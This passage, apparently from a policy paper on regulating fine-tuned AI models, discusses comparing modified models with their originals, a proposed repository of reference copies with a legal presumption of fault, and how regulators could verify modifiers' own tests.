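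Comparing a modified model with the original also requires access to both versions. A company that fine-tunes an open model can keep the original weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer has both versions and could automatically run the same tests on every fine-tune. For cases where the original is no longer available, Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies of their models. If the original showed the same fault as the modified version, the fault would not be the modifier's. To encourage deposits, they suggest a new law under which courts would presume that a developer without a reference copy was at fault unless it could show otherwise.

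The modifier would normally run the tests itself and would have a reason to prefer a result that shows little change. The AI Office could repeat some of the tests on models whose weights are public. It would have to know that a private fine-tune exists before it could test it, so the registration that Williams and colleagues propose for covered modifiers may matter as much as the choice of measure.
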